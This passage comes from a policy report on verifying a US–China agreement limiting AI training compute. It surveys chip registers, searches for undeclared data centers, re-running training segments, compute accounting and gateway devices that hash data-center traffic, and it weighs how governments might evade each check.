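Critics reply that export controls lead Beijing to see every American request for information as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is reasonable, since the Chip Security Act would use location checks to enforce a restriction aimed largely at China. An agreement might use the same technology, but Chinese officials would have to trust Washington not to use the results to choose its next target. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the three bills as turning trade into a weapon.

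The arrangement is also one-sided. BIS gathers data on chips bound for China and tells China nothing about the much larger number in American data centers. A treaty that kept this imbalance would give China little assurance and a strong reason to leave Huawei's chips out of any register.

The dispute depends largely on how long China will need American chips. If it will need them for another decade, Washington can wait to offer access until it has a serious verification proposal. If Chinese factories will meet most of the demand within a few years, the offer loses value each year. China's refusal to take many H200s suggests that the offer may already be worth less than Washington supposes, at least for older chips. Access to Blackwell chips might be more tempting, but the AI Overwatch Act would stop the president from offering it for at least 18 months.

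The United States is building a supply chain that excludes China. In December 2025 it launched a partnership called Pax Silica with a declaration on secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the following months. The partnership also produced the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Anews reports that the declaration's ten signatories will set up working groups on supply chains and security, and that the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterward.

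These working groups could help with a chip register by agreeing on common shipping records and how to share them. But on the day Singapore signed the declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule that names Singapore as a diversion risk. The United Arab Emirates also signed, and it too faces license requirements. If the United States wants partners to open their records for a later agreement with China, it will have to convince them that they won't lose their own supply of chips because of what they disclose.

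## Searching for undeclared data centers

Once an agreement has taken effect and each government has declared its data centers and the chips in them, inspectors can check the declared sites. But a government that meant to cheat would leave a site off its list, so the other parties also have to search for undeclared data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, expect the search for undeclared data centers to be the first part of verification to fail as compute limits get lower. Small undeclared buildings are much harder to find than large ones, although declared chips are no harder to monitor in a small building. They also think the search matters most when an agreement begins. If every new chip from then on goes to a monitored site, a cheater has only the chips it held back at the start. Those chips could run for years, though, so the search would have to continue.

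It makes sense to start with methods that cover a whole country cheaply and end with ones that can determine whether a single building is an undeclared data center.

| Step | Signal | What else produces the same signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Compare chips made with chips declared | More chips delivered than declared | Chips in transit, in storage or scrapped; errors in the estimates |
| 2. List candidate sites | News reports, permits, land deals, equipment orders | Warehouses, factories and ordinary commercial secrecy |
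| 3. Look from above | Cooling units, rows of backup generators, a substation | Conventional data centers, hospitals, some factories |
| 4. Check power and cooling | Heavy demand that barely changes between day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 5. Seek human sources or an inspection | Testimony, financial records, the chips themselves | Mistaken or invented reports; chips with a permitted use |

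### Chips that nobody has located

Step 1 is to subtract the number of chips a country declares from the number that records show it received. If it received two million and declares 1.9 million, 100,000 are unaccounted for. But an honest declaration can also leave a gap. If a country receives 100,000 chips a month, takes two months to install them and declares only installed chips, the gap would be 200,000. Inspectors would need to see the uninstalled chips before they could conclude that any were missing.

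No government keeps such records for the whole world, so Koopmanschap and Barten use public estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch had found the buildings that held about three million (15 percent) of 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

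Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of that remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is not reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

The 85 percent of the world's AI chips counted as unlocated are those that outside researchers have not matched to a building, often because they have not tried, so they are not necessarily hidden. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so its catalog can omit even a cluster that a university advertises on its website. Some chips counted as sold may also not be installed yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that manufacturers may record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, and that installation can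 take weeks or months after delivery.

Epoch AI infers who owns chips from revenue rather than serial numbers, so its ownership figures are also inexact. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners describes using analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. This works fairly well because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimates show what a company probably bought, which may differ from what it still has. Epoch's estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips, which it has presumably counted under some other buyer.

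The upper limit of a million chips is therefore less certain than it looks. An error of only 5 percent in the 20.2 million total would be another million chips. The limit also assumes that companies declare all their known purchases, but a government could order one of its companies to leave some undeclared. A chip register would solve this for new chips, but counts of older ones would still depend on estimates like Epoch's.

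Both chip totals are out of date, and Epoch has located much more since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data center catalog gives an estimate of 46 percent as of 3 December, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch could therefore be missing between 21 and 70 percent of global AI compute.

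The older coverage figure, 15 percent, is a share of chips, while the newer one, 46 percent, is a share of computing power, so the increase does not mean that coverage tripled. The largest new sites tend to have the fastest chips, so the same buildings would make up a larger share of computing power than of chips.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Photographing all of China once at the lowest price would cost roughly $144 million, and analysts would still have to search the pictures. A government can use its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, without the other side's permission, but it needs some idea of where to point them.

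Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and compared them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. In Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

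Epoch distinguishes data centers from warehouses by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Analysts need images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or finer to see most of these features, and even sharper images to count the fans on a chiller. Building practices also vary by country. Operators in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations indoors, so analysts cannot rely on seeing one.

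Permits can provide details that photographs can't. American data centers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, each one's power and the owner's name. The listed owner may be an unfamiliar shell company. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions a Meta project that operated under the name Wildcat LLC. Ordinary developers use shell companies too, so finding one is weak evidence of cheating.

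Once Epoch has found a site, it estimates the computing equipment's power from the cooling:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity. The building's IT power would be lower, because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have an IT power between about 70 and 140 megawatts.

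Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and so calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Estimating the number of chips in a data center from its power requires knowing which chips are inside. Epoch usually infers this from the owner and the opening date. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips are difficult to determine from satellite images. This is even harder for an undeclared site, where the owner is also unknown. Images can still be used to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists studied sites in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis in Tennessee and found that announced timelines did not always match what was on the ground.

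Epoch AI can also measure sites in China. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and chips equal to 81,000 H100s. But Huawei has disclosed information about that site, so measuring it does not test whether Epoch could find a secret one. Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch covered in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch's method works best where governments publish permits, and a government hiding a data center is unlikely to publish its permit.

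### Why 10 megawatts became the limit for satellites

Koopmanschap and Barten define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the point at which it stops working, expressed as a compute threshold or an equivalent measure such as facility size. For satellites, they put it at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites use cooling equipment that many other buildings also have.

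| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

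The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

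Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the classifier saw. If it correctly identified all of 30 sites, for example, it could still miss almost 10 percent of all such sites. They also do not report a false alarm rate. If a country had five million commercial buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 5,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the estimate rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

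Converting megawatts into chips adds more uncertainty. Ten megawatts for 10,000 H100s allows one kilowatt per chip, but each H100 in a cluster needs about 1.5 kilowatts once servers and networking are included, so 10 megawatts would power only about 6,700. Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in its catalog, at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 11,800 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts. At Huawei's Horinger site, the same power supports about 4,800.

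The estimate of 10,000 is therefore reasonable today, give or take a factor of two, but it will rise as chips become more efficient. A site just under 10 megawatts with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. Negotiators should express the limits of satellite detection in megawatts and convert them again at each treaty review.

Some large data centers already lack the usual signs. Epoch says Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside and can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, although it expects the design to become less practical as chips generate more heat. A 10-megawatt site needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. Cooling towers look odd on a building that small but would attract much less notice on a large factory. Among American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters, 43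 percent have a cooling tower.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Electricity records

A data center's power demand stays high at night, when an office building's drops. An electricity company could search its billing records for customers whose demand is large and steady, and verifiers could compare the results with the list of buildings that looked suspicious in overhead images. A site disguised as a warehouse would stand out if it used as much power as a small town.

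However, many other facilities also have flat electricity demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check individually. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, and the smallest of these also resemble millions of ordinary businesses.

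The main weakness of power records is that the monitored country's utilities hold them, so its government could falsify the bills. A site could also generate its own electricity. Satellites might then spot the gas turbines, though a factory may have turbines too.

Other sensors work only at close range. Instruments near a building can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, and seismic sensors may reveal activity underground, which could help confirm a suspicion that a disused mine contains a data center. Intercepting communications would reveal little about a training run, because the heaviest traffic is between chips inside the site.

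### Witnesses and financial records

A hidden data center needs electricians, technicians and people to order the equipment, and any of them might reveal it. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). With 20 employees, it would be 18 percent. But employees' decisions are not independent, because they share the same loyalties and fear the same police, which helps explain how the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons program for so long.

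A whistleblower needs protection from retaliation and usually some reason to take the risk. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on a developer's safety risks, but it probably would not cover an electrician at an undeclared site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, favors rewards modeled on those US securities regulators pay. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards and anonymous reporting to people who report violations of chip export controls. It would not cover someone who reported an illegal training run on legally bought chips.

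If a technician in China reports an undeclared data center, American law cannot protect them from the Chinese police. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the weapons work there. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could promise informants asylum, but they would have to leave their country first, ideally with their families.

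Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence around 2000 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his claims in its case for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted inventing them. An informant's story about a hidden data center would need physical evidence to support it, such as an unexplained power line or chips whose serial numbers the register lists at another site.

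Formal interviews have a different weakness, because the government can influence the people inspectors want to question. In January 2003 the chief United Nations weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that Iraqis his team had asked to interview privately refused to speak without an official present or outside a government office. Their refusal looked like concealment, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpile. The witnesses may simply have feared how their government would treat anyone who spoke to inspectors alone.

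Financial investigators can look for the purchases needed to build a data center. At $30,000 each, the chips for a site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, not counting the building and power supply. Rahman thinks authorities can easily detect purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars by private companies in market economies. The Super Micro case suggests that this is too optimistic, because prosecutors didn't bring charges until the year after the alleged shipments. A government could hide the cost more easily than a smuggler by putting it in a secret military budget.

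When these sources point to the same address, the remaining step is to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that one party suspects. The inspection can show whether the building contains AI chips, which none of the earlier steps can do with certainty.

### Data centers under the sea

A government might try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Cold water makes cooling easy, and existing submarine cables can carry enough power. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial underwater modules off Hainan.

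Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. A state could install spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

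They also assessed how outsiders could detect such a site:

- **Heat:** At a depth of about 35 meters, even a modest current would probably spread the warmth until satellites could not distinguish it from natural variation. A calm lake might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees Celsius at the surface, which would be easier to notice.
- **Sound:** Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating sensor might hear them from 5 to 20 kilometers away, which would usually place it inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.
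- **Construction:** Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can install the power cables that a large site would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a finished site might escape detection completely, but that monitors would be much more likely to catch it during construction or maintenance. They consider such a site a less likely way to cheat than a converted mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. The acoustic figures are rough estimates, not measurements of a real AI cluster. Watching ships would not reveal a cable laid before the treaty began unless repair vessels kept returning to it.

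### Training across many small sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many sites, each too small for anyone to notice. Using a simulation, Rahman at MIRI found that such runs could exceed the thresholds in existing laws and proposed treaties, but that their cost rises steeply with scale. The simulation extrapolates far beyond any published experiment, so its results are least certain for the largest runs.

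Satellites and power records are little help in finding such small sites. Rahman therefore rated six other countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments. These ratings are his own judgments. The last column gives the existing evidence for each one.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
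| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Small tests on machines whose operators were not cheating |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | A long record in US securities law, none for hidden AI training |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | The same simulation |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Arms control visits, mostly to declared sites |
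| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No proven method |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | The same simulation; an extreme burden on the public |

A chip register is promising because splitting training across sites is inefficient and takes more chips in total than using a single large site. The more chips a cheating developer needs, the more likely it is that some are already registered. It would also be a warning sign if many registered chips stopped responding to location checks at once. But chips already in use may not support such checks, and a developer could add some of these older chips to a training run. The register will therefore leave a gap until they wear out.

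The registration rule in the MIRI draft was originally based only on a cluster's speed, but the size of the model a cluster can train also depends on its memory. The revised rule would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations would remain exempt.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) says this change closes the loophole and nearly doubles a cheat's costs. In the full paper, Rahman is more cautious, estimating that it would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. He says it would not make evasion impossible. A government could probably afford a 50 percent increase, but the additional sites might matter more, because each one needs equipment, visits from technicians and somebody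 to pay the bills.

That would help whistleblowers and investigators, since a larger operation involves more people who could expose it. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, but no test supports this claim. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as weak against governments, because a program run by one country cannot easily reach people working for another.

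In support of inspections, Rahman cites the 18 visits a year that the United States and Russia could make to each other's nuclear facilities. These visits are a weak precedent for inspecting undeclared sites, because the inspectors went to declared bases and the visits stopped in 2020. Inspecting one small site could still uncover equipment orders or network records that lead to others. But with some recent methods, training can continue after a site is lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected locations in a coordinated operation.

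## Checking what a declared data center is computing

Counting the chips in a declared data center shows how much it could have computed, but not what it computed. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an operator declares that its 20,000 H100s spent the last three months answering users' questions. The same chips could have completed a banned run in about two weeks. The inspector has to check that the chips did the declared work and no other large computation.

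An inspector who read all of the operator's code and data could largely determine what a data center is computing, but few operators would risk exposing their weights and methods. Researchers are therefore looking for checks that show an inspector whether the operator's declaration is accurate and reveal very little else.

Ordinary computer security offers limited help because it usually relies on trusting somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a government organized the cheating, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the customer might all take part.

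### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the possible checks into six layers. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Their working paper has not gone through formal peer review.

| Layer | How it works | State of development in 2025 |
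| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Limited versions exist, but probably would not withstand a government |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Proposal |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and a separate trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Proposal, with limited laboratory tests of the repeated work |
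| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | In use in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | In use in other fields |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. For example, Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A secret run might involve far fewer, though.

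The layers also protect each other. An engineer who wanted to secretly alter a chip's design would normally need approval from several colleagues, any of whom might report it. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their study also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete system might miss the smallest runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

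### Re-running part of a training run

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", a way to show that a model came from a particular training run. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to check whether large training runs comply with rules. An inspector repeats a small, random part of the training and checks whether the result matches.

1. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model partway through. It also records the code, the settings, the order of the training data and the random numbers it used.
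2. The operator gives the inspector a hash of each checkpoint and record, which reveals none of the weights but would expose any later change.
3. After the run, the inspector picks segments at random. A segment is the training between two neighboring checkpoints.
4. The operator loads the starting checkpoint, code and data for each chosen segment into a trusted cluster, a small computing center that both sides guard.
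5. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The inspector learns only whether they match.

The inspector supplies and runs the chips in the trusted cluster so that the operator can't rig them, while the operator controls the doors and the communications so that the inspector can't remove the weights. Baker and colleagues say that building such clusters is part of the work still to be done.

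The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the training, because random sampling works here as it does for checking chips' serial numbers. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector checks n of them:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

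The amount of computing these checks take depends on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. If the operator divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which a trusted cluster with 1,000 H100s could do in about nine days. With only 10,000 segments, each is ten times as long, and the same 300 checks would take almost three months. But saving more checkpoints takes more storage. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about two terabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints would need at least 200 petabytes.

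Inspectors can check other work in a similar way. They would recompute a random sample of a chatbot's answers, or repeat a weather simulation's calculation between two saved states.

The 95 percent figure assumes that the operator faked at least 1 percent of the segments. An operator that joined the records of two different runs might need only one false segment, at the point where they meet. If there are 100,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Inspectors would therefore also need a test quick enough to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

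The figure also assumes that a false segment always fails the check, but a skilled cheat might construct one that passes. Choi and colleagues proposed several defenses in 2023. For instance, the inspector could ensure that the operator chose neither the model's random starting weights nor the order of the training data. The inspector could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was most recently trained on, as a genuinely trained model should.

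Choi and colleagues tested these defenses only in limited experiments. Randomizing the data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it trains, and developers now devote much more of their compute to reinforcement learning than in 2023.

The operator's code also needs checking, because a program presented as training a model might instead load weights prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to divide their training code into standard parts. The inspector could then replace one part, such as the one that calculates corrections to the weights, with a version known to be correct. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all these defenses are rules of thumb that somebody may find a way around.

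### Why an honest re-run may not match

A computer can get different answers when it adds the same numbers in a different order, because it rounds after each step. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but they add a great many numbers. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Each training step also starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow. The trusted cluster can't just compare hashes of the two results, because a difference in the last digit would produce a different hash.

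One solution is to accept small differences between results. In some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating. But negotiators would have to agree on how much difference to allow. The limit would have to be loose enough for honest operators to pass, which could let some cheating go undetected.

Another approach is to remove the variation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that many programs for running trained models already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests are the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software for its V4 model that gives the same result however it groups the requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. An operator would still have to log its software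 versions and random numbers, how it grouped the requests, and how it divided the work among chips.

Repeating a computation exactly normally requires the same kind of chip, which is awkward if the inspector suspects the chip's maker of helping the operator. The inspector could imitate the chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip. That would be practical only for very small samples.

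### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running can confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done something else as well. To find out, an inspector can use compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the site could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − (declared FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per chip-hour)

For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Its operator declares one training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and re-running supports the claim. At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100 does 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour, so the run accounts for about 20.8 million chip-hours. That leaves less than 0.8 million chip-hours, so the site seems to have had little time for anything else.

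But if the operator's engineers had reached 50 percent of peak speed, the declared run would have taken only 16.7 million chip-hours. The other 4.9 million chip-hours would have been enough for a secret run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the size at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

The inspector could protect against this by assuming 50 percent efficiency. But an honest operator that managed only 40 percent could not account for 4.9 million of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that engineers achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it. They admit that this help would transfer technology, which governments may not want to give a rival.

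Power meters can show when the chips were busy, but estimating FLOP from electricity use is difficult. Computing per watt depends on numerical precision, memory use and temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP in which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who saw the extra work on a power meter would have to decide whether it was repetition or a second job. An agreement could limit this repetition, but that would make training less efficient.

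Patterns in power use and network traffic may give better evidence than totals. Training a model and using it to answer questions often produce different patterns, and laboratory studies have used such measurements to classify computing jobs successfully. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise the difference, perhaps by accepting training that was 20 percent slower. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the pattern of an approved job. After that, the inspector would watch only the meters and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. They estimate this would take less than two years to develop.

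An inspector could also limit the traffic between chips instead of interpreting it. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer text questions efficiently without connecting to others. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The inspector could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. They think existing equipment would make this possible in less than a year.

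How well slow connections between pods enforce an agreement depends on its compute limit. At the faster 8-bit rate, a pod of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days without help from other pods, so slow connections would not enforce the MIRI draft's ban. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same pod about 25 years. Better methods for training over slow connections would make limiting connection speed less effective, and the limit would also hinder some permitted work, such as generating video.

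### Hashing all the traffic of a data center

An operator that trained a secret model would usually need to get the model or its answers out of the building to benefit from them. Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device to check what leaves, which would be installed on the cables between a data center and the outside world.

1. All data entering or leaving the site passes through the device.
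2. The device computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator has to store the original data.
3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, then repeats the declared computation to see whether it produces the same output.

If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would expose it with a probability of about 96 percent.

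The design does not need a processor that both governments trust. Optical splitters, which are simple pieces of glass fiber, give the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes got through. The device also replaces parts of each message that an operator could use for hidden signals, and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. This requires random numbers that neither side should be able to choose, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

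If every check succeeds, the inspector has good evidence that the traffic on those cables came from declared work. The checks don't rule out other work at the site. For example, a server inside could hold a secret model that someone later carries out on a hard drive. The device also can't determine whether the declared work was allowed, so the secure facility has to check that separately.

The check therefore depends on physical security. Inspectors have to know that no other cable leaves the building, nobody installs a hidden transmitter, and staff do not remove stored data. Cankaya and colleagues do not try to solve these problems.

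Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only as a software simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic in a similar way at 100 gigabits per second, so the gap may be less serious than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

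The largest remaining weakness they found comes from rounding. If the inspector accepts answers that differ slightly from the re-run, the operator can hide information in its choice among acceptable answers. Based on a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, they estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and making re-runs match exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

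### Limiting unintended signals

Computers give off radio waves, sound and other unintended signals, which an operator might use to send data past the network taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes limiting this leakage a design requirement. A data center's defenses would have to keep the total flow of hidden data to a few kilobits per second, but would not have to block every signal. At five kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

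The proposed defenses include metal enclosures, filters on the power cables, sensors, guards and unannounced inspections. MIRI estimates the equipment at $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight server racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' cost. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden parts could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

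The estimate comes from a three-week study of published research, and nobody has built a prototype of the whole system. MIRI is optimistic partly because a government that wants to cheat and remain in the agreement has to evade every sensor and inspection, since a single failure would expose it. This reasoning would not apply to a government that no longer cared about being caught.

A few kilobits per second is thousands of times less than the 40 megabits that rounding might let through in the worst case, so negotiators should insist on exact re-runs before they spend much on enclosures.

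### Features inside the chip or devices outside it

If every chip kept a reliable record of its own work, inspectors would need much less of this equipment. The chip could, for example, sign a certificate that a given model came from certain code and data. Developers released a limited open-source version of such certificates in 2023. Chips could also use secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, so that an operator could not turn off the recording.

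| | Features inside the chip | Devices outside the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | The inspector must trust a chip that the operator's own country may have designed or made | Both sides can examine simple devices and watch their manufacture |
| Evidence | A direct record of code and data | Traffic or power measurements, which leave a margin of error |
| Readiness | Limited versions exist; a secure one might take three to five years | Some meters exist; most methods still need development |
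| Cost | Possibly the replacement of millions of chips | Up to one device per chip, plus trusted clusters |

Chip security has a poor record. By Intel's count, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies Intel and AMD use to protect data and check a chip's integrity. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that held a high security certification. These researchers had small budgets, and a government could spend far more on an attack.

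Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if the United States and China both paid for new chips, the inspector would still have to make sure the factory had followed the agreed design.

External devices avoid the worst of these problems because engineers can keep them simple and add them to existing chips. They could also be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues recommend that both countries use the same published design, keep the devices off the internet and let operators take apart a random sample. Precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

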